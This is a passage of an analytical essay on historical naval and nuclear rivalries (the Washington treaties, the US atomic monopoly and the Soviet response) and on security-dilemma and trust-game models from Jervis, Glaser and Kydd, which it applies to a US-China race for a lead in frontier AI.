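Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation to the Washington Conference, thought that Japan could not afford a war with the United States because it would have to borrow the money from Americans. In Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, an American writer thought that limiting naval competition might save Japan from ruin, or from a premature war to justify its spending. The American lead that persuaded Tokyo to accept limits was mainly in money and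 industry, since the United States had not yet built most of the fleet that Japan feared.

### The revolt against the ratio

Opposition began inside the delegation, whose senior naval expert, Katō Kanji, regarded 70 per cent as the minimum for national security. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how, through the 1920s, officers of the Naval General Staff, who planned for war, increasingly resisted the Navy Ministry, which had to find the money. Meanwhile the navy modernised its old battleships and built cruisers, destroyers and submarines, whose numbers the Washington treaty did not limit.

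In 1930 a conference in London extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan obtained nearly 70 per cent of American strength in these ships overall and equality in submarines, a better ratio than it had in battleships. Yet the reaction in Japan was much worse than in 1922. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had overruled the Naval General Staff, and his opponents accused him of usurping the Emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year.

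In September 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, without the government's approval, and in May 1932 a group of young naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. According to *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity, the navy lost control of the public debate after these shocks and began campaigning under its own name in mid-1933 to regain it. The navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, also forced leading supporters of the treaties into retirement.

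*Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) dates the navy's demand for a drastic revision to 1934. Japan asked for one ceiling for all the major fleets, and Britain and the United States refused. When the government decided to leave, the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported "great rejoicings" and said naval chiefs had radioed the news to their squadrons and bases. Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934. It walked out of another conference in London in January 1936, and the treaty expired on 31 December.

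Japan left legally, since the treaty allowed any member to withdraw with two years' notice. An American official made this point in a telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. He thought Japan had acted illegally when it breached the Nine-Power Treaty, which protected China. In a statement printed in *Full Security*, on Papers Past, Japan promised friendly negotiations and said it looked forward to sweeping cuts in armaments, once the other powers saw that its claims were fair.

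Fatton calls the withdrawal a decisive step towards the Pacific War because of the arms race and tension that followed. In 1940 Congress authorised a huge expansion of the American fleet. Japanese planners calculated in 1941 that Japan had about 70 per cent of American naval strength, the ratio it had sought in 1921, and that this would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. The expected decline was a reason to attack early, and the American oil embargo in the summer of 1941 was a more urgent one.

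### What held the Japanese concession in place

The Washington ratio lasted almost fifteen years, far longer than Germany's acceptance of 16:10. Each side gave up ships it wanted, the base freeze protected Japan in its own waters, and the treaty saved money that Japan's government badly needed. Those benefits remained in 1934, but control of Japanese policy had shifted, and Japan's ambitions in China had changed in ways that made war with the United States more likely and a smaller fleet more dangerous for Japan.

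American strength did change, but the effect on Japan is unclear. Through the 1920s and early 1930s the United States built well below its treaty limits while Japan built almost up to its own, so the actual gap was narrower than the treaty ratio. In March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limits. Years of American neglect may have encouraged Japan to ask for more, or the new programme may have alarmed it, as the spiral model would predict. The Japanese navy had been preparing its campaign against the ratio since 1933, so the American law is unlikely to have been the original cause of Japan's decision to leave the treaty system, but it may have strengthened the case for leaving.

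The 5:5:3 ratio also weakened the treaty because it publicly ranked Japan below Britain and the United States, and any Japanese opponent could cite it. Britain had given way in the Americas piece by piece, and nobody had published a figure for its inferiority. The ratio remained an insult long after Japanese voters had come to take the savings and the base freeze for granted.

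## 1945–1991: The Soviet Union behind the United States

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That monopoly is the closest precedent for a commanding lead in AI. The Soviet Union responded by racing, and by the early 1970s it had roughly caught up. After 1985 it gave up the contest, although by then it had more nuclear warheads than the United States. It therefore behaved at first as if the American lead had provoked it, and forty years later as if the lead had deterred it.

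### Stalin's decree of August 1945

Joseph Stalin authorised research on an atomic bomb in 1942, but the project stayed small. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July 1945 and to use one against Japan if the test worked. Yet neither Stalin nor his closest colleagues understood how much the bomb would matter in international politics until the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

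Two weeks later Stalin signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that created a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police. The committee had its own staff and budget, and no outside organisation could interfere in the bomb project or ask about it without special permission. The order called for uranium from Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia as well as the Soviet Union, and made Beria responsible for organising spying on foreign bomb programmes. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked.

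Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, explains that Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give Washington the upper hand in the peace settlement. Holloway thinks President Harry Truman mainly wanted Japan to surrender, but also believed the bomb would help him deal with Stalin. Instead, it made Stalin harder to deal with.

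The Soviet bomb project is one of the clearest examples of a rival responding to a lead as the provocation view predicts. Although the Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the war, it multiplied its effort to build a bomb within two weeks of Hiroshima. But Hiroshima also proved that a bomb would work, which made the project much less risky. Stalin might have expanded it for that reason even if he had not felt threatened.

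The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months later than its government had planned but several years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought probable. Espionage helped a great deal. It gave Kurchatov a clear grasp of American progress, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, and the first Soviet bomb copied the American design used on Nagasaki. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. By that estimate, spying shortened the American monopoly by a few years at most.

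### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to use its lead to bring the bomb under international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

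Moscow proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing controls. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare calls the American offer generous, but adds that the Soviet government saw it as a way to obstruct the Soviet programme while leaving the Americans the option of keeping their own bombs. In December 1946 the commission approved the American proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the talks then stalled.

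Each side had a reasonable worry. The Americans feared giving up their only advantage over a much larger army without knowing whether Stalin was cheating. The Soviets feared opening their country to inspectors and stopping their own work while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. If an AI leader offered to share control only after its rivals had accepted inspection, the rivals would have the same objection as the Soviets, even if the offer were sincere.

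### What the monopoly gained

American negotiators hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviet side more flexible at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945. Stalin instead adopted a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness", because he feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war and less willing to compromise.

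The Soviets did act cautiously. Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* lists their retreats in these years. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and when Truman refused, the Soviet military barred its ships and planes from going near the northern island of Hokkaido. Stalin pulled his troops out of Iran in 1946, dropped his demand for control of the Turkish Straits, and told French and Italian communists to work within coalition governments. But in Eastern Europe, where his army already stood, he imposed communist rule despite American objections.

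In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the Western-occupied parts of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, though none had the equipment to carry atomic bombs. The West supplied the city by air, and Stalin accepted defeat in 1949 without escalating. Avey attributes some of that restraint to fear of the bomb, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when they decided on the blockade. Stalin's war-weary country had other reasons to avoid a new war.

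### Why the United States did not strike first

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly, by threat or by war, to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of a study of the question, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and General Curtis LeMay among the advocates the study discusses. Russell wanted to threaten Stalin with war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, to prevent a later war in which both sides had it.

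In *Nuclear Monopoly*, Quester sets out the case for a preventive war against the Soviet Union and asks why the United States never fought one. He answers that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, reaches a similar conclusion. It adds the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made waiting seem safer.

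The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the United States was more tempted by preventive war than most scholars had realised, and in *The Cold War and After* (2012) he admits that his own research changed his mind on this. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), Betts finds the book's evidence useful but thinks Trachtenberg is a little too sympathetic to the logic of preventive war. Gentile supports part of Trachtenberg's claim. He finds that the idea became widespread in American planning after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country should never strike first.

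Moral aversion cannot fully explain American restraint, because planners were ready to drop atomic bombs on Soviet cities if the Soviet Union started a war. Military weakness also held the United States back. Avey reports that the country had 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When LeMay took over the bomber force and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target.

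The Soviet army could have overrun most of Western Europe within months. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. In a preventive war, the United States would first have lost the allies it wanted to protect. By the time the American arsenal was large enough to change this, the Soviet Union had bombs too. Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) shows that American officials in the early 1950s worried constantly about losing their advantage. President Dwight Eisenhower publicly rejected preventive war in 1954 on moral, political and other grounds.

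The monopoly was therefore less commanding than it looked, since the United States had too few bombs to win a war or dictate terms. A lead in AI models could be just as hard to turn into power over a rival, especially one that is strong in other fields. The United States built bombs slowly in the first years, while Truman still hoped for international control. The Soviet Union did not slow down in return, and American production rose quickly as relations grew worse.

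### From monopoly to parity

The Soviet test of 1949 made the United States race harder. In January 1950 Truman announced that it would develop the hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the atomic bomb. The United States tested a full design in November 1952 and the Soviet Union did so in November 1955, so the leader's advantage in the new weapon lasted three years. NSC 68, a paper that officials sent Truman in April 1950, called for a rapid build-up of all forces. The Korean War, which began that June, gave him the political support to pay for it.

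The totals for 1950 and 1962 in the table below come from Holloway. The warhead totals for 1972 are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The missile figures for 1972 come from that year's arms agreement and include Soviet launchers under construction.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American long-range missiles | Soviet long-range missiles |
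|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | A handful | 0 | 0 |
| 1962 | Over 27,000 | About 3,300 | 347 | 108 |
| 1972 | About 26,500 | About 14,500 | About 1,710 | About 2,350 |

American records released later put the US stockpile at 299 warheads in 1950, but either figure shows an overwhelming lead. In 1962 the United States still had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. It also had bomber bases close to Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union had none near the United States.

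Americans often failed to see how far ahead they were, and a leader that makes this mistake may race as if it were behind. In 1955 air force intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have many more bombers than the United States, and after the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 many people feared a "missile gap". Soviet secrecy and boasting fed these fears, as did the interests of American agencies. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead in missiles.

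### Berlin and Cuba

Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin, tried to win concessions from the stronger side by threatening it. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin, and in 1961 he set a similar deadline. Soviet ground forces greatly outnumbered Western ones around the city. Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, both refused to leave, and Khrushchev let each deadline pass. In August 1961 he built the Berlin Wall to keep East Germans from escaping.

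In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba, along with 50,000 troops. Holloway accepts that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but thinks the mixture of forces shows that improving the Soviet strategic position was the greater aim. Medium-range missiles in Cuba could reach American cities, which partly made up for the Soviet shortage of long-range missiles. The American lead thus provoked a shortcut that brought both countries close to nuclear war.

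Kennedy discovered the missile sites in October, ordered a naval quarantine of Cuba and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed. In return Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev gave up more than Kennedy did, and because the Jupiter deal was secret, the world saw a Soviet defeat.

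Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years after the Cuban missile crisis. One of them had drafted an indictment in case he resisted, accusing him of damaging the country's prestige by retreating over Berlin and of bringing the world to the brink of nuclear war with his adventure in Cuba. A leader who concedes under pressure can be punished for it at home, which gives his successors a reason to avoid being put in the same position.

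Under Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet Union built missiles faster than the United States had expected. Its land-based long-range missiles rose from 36 in 1962 to about 1,600 in 1972, counting those under construction. The usual explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis had humiliated the Soviet Union. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again.

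The dates only partly support the view that the Cuban missile crisis caused the Soviet missile build-up. Moscow approved development of the heavy R-36 missile in April 1962, six months before the crisis. It approved the lighter UR-100, which it deployed in the largest numbers, in March 1963. The Soviet Union already wanted to catch up, so the crisis probably made the build-up larger and protected it from budget cuts. A leader that wins a confrontation with a rival that has the means to grow should expect a similar response.

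In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States was still far ahead, but the fear that the Cuban missile crisis had caused on both sides probably mattered more than its lead. The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their main weapons until 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement. By then the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, and the United States had begun to put several warheads on each of its own.

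### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Political scientists have used statistics to test whether the stronger nuclear power gets its way. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig argues that it does. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest over who will run the greater risk of war, and reasons that the state with more weapons can hold out longer because it would suffer less in a war. He examined 52 cases of one nuclear state facing another in crises between 1945 and 2001, and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to achieve its aims, even after allowing for conventional strength.

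Kroenig's 52 observations overstate the evidence because he counts each confrontation twice, once from each side. They represent 26 pairs of states, several of them from the same crisis. The United States was usually the superior power and was often defending what it already had. States may fight harder to keep something than to gain it, which could produce the same pattern even if extra warheads had no effect.

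Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied more than 200 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, in which a state threatened force to make another change its behavior. Threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. They argue that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory, and that using them would do the user so much harm that targets rarely believe the threat. But few of their cases set one nuclear state against another, and their data leave out cases where a state gave way before anyone made an explicit demand. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether having nuclear weapons helps a state coerce others than about whether superiority helps one nuclear power against another.

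The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Many of the wins Kroenig counts are successful defences, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only attempts to make another state give something up. Berlin is consistent with both, because the United States, with more nuclear weapons but fewer local troops, kept its position in the city without making the Soviet Union surrender anything. Cuba is the better example of coercion, but the United States also had far stronger conventional forces nearby, so the outcome does not show which kind of superiority mattered.

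Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reject the statistical approach. They argue that crises depend on individual leaders, miscalculation and accident, and that treating crises as interchangeable data points hides what decided them. They also point out that the superior side made concessions too. Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey is an example. The paper has a policy aim, which is to oppose the current American nuclear build-up, but its warning about inferring cause from statistics is sound.

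Leaders could misjudge why their rivals had yielded. Eisenhower believed that his nuclear hints had ended the Korean War, though Russian archives suggest that Stalin's death mattered more. Khrushchev believed that his missile threats had driven Britain and France out of Egypt in 1956, though American financial pressure was probably the main reason. He then tried the same method over Berlin and Cuba.

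The nuclear record moderately supports Anthropic's expectation that a large lead in AI would deter aggression, but gives little support to its hope of leverage over Beijing. Nuclear superiority may help a state hold what it has, but it rarely made a nuclear rival give up something important without compensation.

### The retreat of 1985–91

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and required the Soviet Union to destroy about twice as many as the United States. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. He withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, and in 1990 accepted a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

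The Soviet Union had about 39,000 nuclear warheads in 1985, against about 23,000 for the United States, so weakness in nuclear weapons cannot explain its retreat at the end of the Cold War. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000–01), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic and technological decline forced the retreat. Soviet growth had slowed since the 1960s and had fallen behind American growth. Defence took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States, and the allies in Eastern Europe needed subsidies. The Soviet Union was also largely shut out as Western companies spread research and production across borders, and Western export controls on advanced technology isolated it further.

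Soviet officers saw the problem before Gorbachev took power. The journalist Leslie Gelb recalled that in 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, told him that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and doubted that it could have one without a political revolution. Brooks and Wohlforth use this kind of evidence to argue that conservatives as well as reformers came to accept the need to cut back. They also argue that decline produced many of Gorbachev's new ideas about security. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 plan for missile defences, alarmed Moscow but probably contributed little to this change, because Soviet scientists advised that cheaper countermeasures could defeat it.

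Robert English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), replies that decline made some change likely but did not determine which change. The Soviet Union could have carried on for years without solving its problems, or become more hostile. He traces the retreat to a group of Soviet intellectuals who since the 1950s had come to see their country as part of a wider Western civilisation, and whose ideas Gorbachev adopted. Archie Brown's *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) argues that no other member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, would have taken the same course in 1985.

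The disagreement is about what another leader would have done with the same economy. Brooks and Wohlforth better explain why cuts were attractive by the mid-1980s and why so few generals resisted them at first. They explain less well why the cuts went so far. Giving up missiles saves money, but a leader who cared mainly about power could have cut spending and still demanded much more in return for German reunification. North Korea became far poorer in the 1990s and kept working towards a bomb. Economic decline probably made the Soviet Union ready to retreat, and Gorbachev's beliefs best explain why it retreated so far and so peacefully.

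### Why the Soviet Union raced first and retreated later

Poverty alone does not explain why the Soviet Union responded differently in the 1940s and the 1980s. In 1945 the American economy was about five times as productive per person as the Soviet one, and the Soviet Union was in ruins, yet it raced. Its economy was recovering quickly in the late 1940s, and Avey calculates that the American economy was less than three times its size by 1949. Soviet leaders could expect to narrow the gap with time. By the 1980s Soviet growth had been slowing for two decades, and they could expect the gap to widen if they waited.

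The technology had changed as well. A state could build an atomic bomb by giving a few thousand scientists and engineers first call on the country's resources, and the Soviet Union had a proven design to copy. Computers and microelectronics improved every year and depended on thousands of competing suppliers, so the secrecy and central command that had suited the bomb project held the electronics industry back. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union copied IBM's computers, but each original was out of date by the time its copy was in production.

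Soviet leaders were also much safer in the 1980s than in 1945. Stalin had no bomb then, and Germany had invaded his country only four years earlier, so he wanted a deterrent and a belt of obedient states to the west. Gorbachev had thousands of warheads that could survive an attack. American strategists had feared this nuclear catch-up for decades, but it let him give up Eastern Europe without exposing the Soviet Union to invasion. By 1988 relations with Reagan had also improved enough that Gorbachev expected the West not to exploit his cuts.

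After the Soviet Union retreated, the United States also sharply cut its warheads and military spending in the 1990s. Unlike in the Anglo-American case, the leader eased off after its rival gave way, though this came after more than forty years of competition.

China's position in AI combines features of both periods. Its developers can copy new training methods, much as Soviet physicists copied the bomb, but its chips depend on a supply chain as complicated as the one the Soviet electronics industry failed to master. China's economy is far larger relative to the American one than the Soviet economy ever was, and Chinese firms are deeply involved in world trade, so Beijing has more reason than Gorbachev had to expect the gap to close. China also has a nuclear deterrent, which makes second place in AI easier to tolerate. The deterrent would no longer reassure Chinese leaders if they came to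 believe that American AI could find their missile submarines or disable their warning systems.

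## 1976–2005: Two models of how a rival reads superior strength

Superior American strength alarmed Stalin and, forty years later, helped persuade Gorbachev to stop competing. The American political scientist Robert Jervis offered a way to think about such differences in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He described how either weakness or strength on one side can lead to war. Which danger should worry a leader more depends mainly on what the rival wants.

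### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and looks for weakness. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout that condenses Jervis's chapter, describes how concessions lead to war in this model. A state makes a concession, expecting it to satisfy the rival, but the rival decides that its threats worked and demands more. When the state finally refuses, the rival does not believe it, pushes too far and starts a war. A government that accepts this model should stay stronger than its rival, threaten clearly and concede little.

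In the spiral model, a state arms or punishes its rival, expecting better behaviour in return. But the rival is afraid, so it arms too and becomes readier to use force. The first state concludes that its measures were too mild and adds to them, until two countries with only minor differences are close to war. A government that accepts this model should reassure its rival, offer rewards and avoid threats.

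Either policy can do harm when a government applies it to the wrong kind of rival. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives an example of each mistake. British leaders in the 1930s thought better diplomacy could have prevented the First World War, so they treated Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, made the opposite mistake in 1949 when a senator asked him about the treaty that created NATO. He said any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was an admission of guilt. An American official who regards the AI lead as plainly defensive could make the same mistake about China, and treat each Chinese effort to catch up as proof that Washington must do more to hold China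 back.

Governments make Acheson's mistake partly because they think well of themselves. They believe that circumstances forced them to act harshly and that the rival knows this, and their schoolbooks leave out harm they did to others. They also often expect a threatened state to give in, when it is more likely to resist, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout. Another MIT OpenCourseWare handout separates spirals driven by such misunderstandings from tragic ones driven by real competition for security. Better communication might end the first kind, but it would not help states that understand each other well and still cannot both be safe.

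The first handout also describes when concessions are dangerous. A state that knows it is an aggressor will take them for weakness, and a strong state will assume that its threats produced them. Concessions are riskier, too, when they strengthen the rival for the next dispute. China, for example, could use advanced chips to train better models and then ask for more. Help with testing models for dangerous behaviour would add much less to Chinese power, so Washington could offer it more safely while unsure of Beijing's aims.

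### Rivals that are both greedy and afraid

Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, refined both models in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992). He calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, such as wealth, prestige or ideology. A security seeker wants only to protect what it has. Threats work best against a greedy state that feels safe, because it has little fear that they could worsen. Reassurance works best with a security seeker that feels unsafe. A state that is both greedy and insecure is the hardest to deal with, because the strength that deters it also makes it more afraid.

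Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) explains how a build-up can alarm even a calm and rational rival. The build-up makes the rival less safe, which gives it more reason to take risks. It is also evidence that the arming state is greedy, because greedy states are more willing to pay for a build-up than states that want only security. If the United States works to extend its AI lead, Beijing can reasonably raise its estimate of American ambition. How far it should do so depends on whether a purely defensive United States would have done the same.

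### When one state's safety threatens another

The security dilemma arises because many measures that protect one state threaten another. Bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but a navy large enough to protect Britain's trade could also cut off Germany's, whatever British ministers intended. In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on two things.

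One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, an arms race is likely. If striking first brings a large advantage, a crisis can become a war that neither government wanted. The other factor is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, peaceful states recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning by building weapons that a peaceful state would not need.

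| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell attack from defence | Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises easily become wars | Arming still causes alarm, but states can be fairly safe at the same time |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Aggression can succeed, but others see it coming | States can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

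Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came closest to the top-left case, largely because its governments expected quick victories when machine guns and trenches actually gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Chinese leaders could similarly act on a belief that AI will bring lasting dominance, even if that belief is wrong.

Nuclear weapons reversed the usual labels of offensive and defensive. Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on being able to strike back. Jervis therefore counts missiles on submarines as defensive, provided governments think of nuclear war only as all-out retaliation. He counts city defences and the ability to hunt missile submarines as offensive, because they could free a state from the fear of retaliation.

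Superior power does not solve the security dilemma. A state much stronger than others loses little if cooperation breaks down, so weaker states have little influence over its behaviour. Jervis expects them to grow apprehensive and arm. This is a problem for the argument that a long AI lead would let the United States relax, because the same lead would give China less influence over US behaviour.

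### Whether frontier AI favours attack

Frontier AI probably favours attack in some uses and defence in others. In computer security, a model that finds software flaws helps both sides. A company that gets the model first can repair its own code before anyone exploits it. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired system, and hospitals, power companies and government offices can take months to install repairs. New models are therefore likely to help attackers first and defenders later.

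A lead makes this worse for the trailing state. The leader can use its better model to find flaws in widely used software, fix them in its own systems and not tell its rival, which cannot find them as quickly. Attack may therefore have the advantage when one side is a year ahead, even if defence has it between equals.

Nuclear uses of AI would alarm a rival most. By Jervis's reasoning, AI that could locate missile submarines or greatly improve missile defence would be offensive, even if its builders wanted it only for protection. Most gains from AI in factories, hospitals and offices have little direct effect on the military balance. They make a country richer over time, which gives a rival some reason for concern but little reason to strike in a crisis.

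Outsiders would find it very hard to tell a defensive AI programme from an offensive one. British observers could count German battleships, and everyone knew roughly what a battleship could do. A general-purpose model can write both medical software and attack code, and the same chips train it for both. A foreign government can see a data centre from a satellite but cannot see what the models inside have learned. It may get some clues from how the leader uses them. Giving software maintainers early access, for example, looks defensive, but the leader's intelligence agencies could use the same model in secret.

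Even a clearly defensive programme might not reassure a rival. Jervis recalls that Hitler fortified Germany's western border, and that his foreign minister expected the fortifications to keep France out while Germany gained influence in Central Europe. Similarly, a state with well-protected computer networks would have less to fear from retaliation if it attacked someone else's.

All this places frontier AI nearer to the top row of Jervis's table, where offence has the advantage. During a large lead it is probably also nearer to the left-hand column, where offensive and defensive postures are hard to tell apart, at least for cyber operations. That favours the provocation prediction, although the danger is smaller than in 1914 because neither country could use a cyber advantage to reliably destroy the other's nuclear forces and occupy its territory. A breakthrough against nuclear forces would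 remove much of that reassurance.

### A lead in Kydd's trust game

Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, modeled the problem mathematically in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as a state's estimate of the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A benign state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, while a greedy one prefers to race whatever the other does. Each state knows its own type but must guess the other's.

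Suppose the trailing state is benign and values the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and only the comparisons between them matter.

| | The leader restrains itself | The leader races |
|---|---|---|
| The trailing state restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| The trailing state races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability the trailing state assigns to the leader being benign, and assume that a benign leader restrains itself and a greedy one races. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

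A larger lead can raise this threshold. If the leader is far ahead and keeps racing, a trailing state that has held back may be helpless, so its payoff might fall from 0 to −2. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, which is greater than 2 + *p* only when *p* is above 4/5.

A larger lead can also lower this threshold. If the trailing state has little hope of catching up, racing against a leader that also races may be worth only 0.5 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + 2.5*p*, and restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/3.

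| What changes | New payoff | Trust the trailing state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | Above 2/3 |
| Holding back while the leader races becomes worse | −2 instead of 0 | Above 4/5 |
| Racing against the leader becomes futile | 0.5 instead of 2 | Above 1/3 |
| Both of these | −2 and 0.5 | Above 5/7 |
| Racing against the leader becomes worse than giving way | −1 instead of 2 | None |
| Mutual restraint fixes the trailing state in second place | 3.5 instead of 4 | Above 4/5 |

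People who expect a rival to concede are usually thinking of the futility of racing, while people who expect provocation are thinking of the danger of being exploited. Both effects can be present at once, and with these numbers they nearly cancel out. A rival will give way even to a leader it distrusts completely only if racing is worse for it than being exploited. Jervis warns that if a state cannot make deadlock the worst outcome for its rival, coercion will probably fail at first and will later convince the rival that the state is aggressive.

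That warning matters because a leader's conduct can change *p* as well as the threshold. Suppose that chip controls make racing so unrewarding that the threshold falls to 1/3, but also cut Beijing's estimate that Washington is benign from 1/2 to 1/4. Beijing would still race, because its estimate is below the threshold. A benign leader that is afraid might race too, so what matters to Beijing is the probability that the leader will hold back, which is lower than the probability that its intentions are good.

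China's position in 2026 suggests a high threshold. Chinese labs were close behind in models, so racing was far from futile, although the gap in compute made it less promising. China's nuclear deterrent gave it less reason to fear exploitation, but talk in Washington of lasting dominance probably increased that fear. The last row of the table shows a further difficulty, because a pause that left the United States a year or two ahead would require China to accept second place even if both sides kept their word.

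### Signals a leader could send

Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can build trust through costly signals, which are actions that a benign state would risk and a greedy one would not. In his model, the two sides meet twice, with less at stake the first time. The first stakes must be low enough for a benign state to risk cooperating, but high enough that a greedy state would rather take its gain at once than wait. Kydd claims that such a level always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

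Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that governments can find a signal that shows benign intent. They argue that a greedy state will copy any signal that requires little sacrifice, while a frightened benign state will not dare to send one that requires a lot. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the dispute with 321 participants at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. The experimenters gave each player benign or greedy payoffs and told the players only the odds that their partner was benign.

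The results partly support Kydd. Two benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the initial stakes were moderate. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative moves came from benign players, so such a move was weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes the figure was nearly 85 per cent, but benign players made those moves less often. When players started with only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at moderate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for governments, but Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, so the failures are a serious problem for Kydd's optimism.

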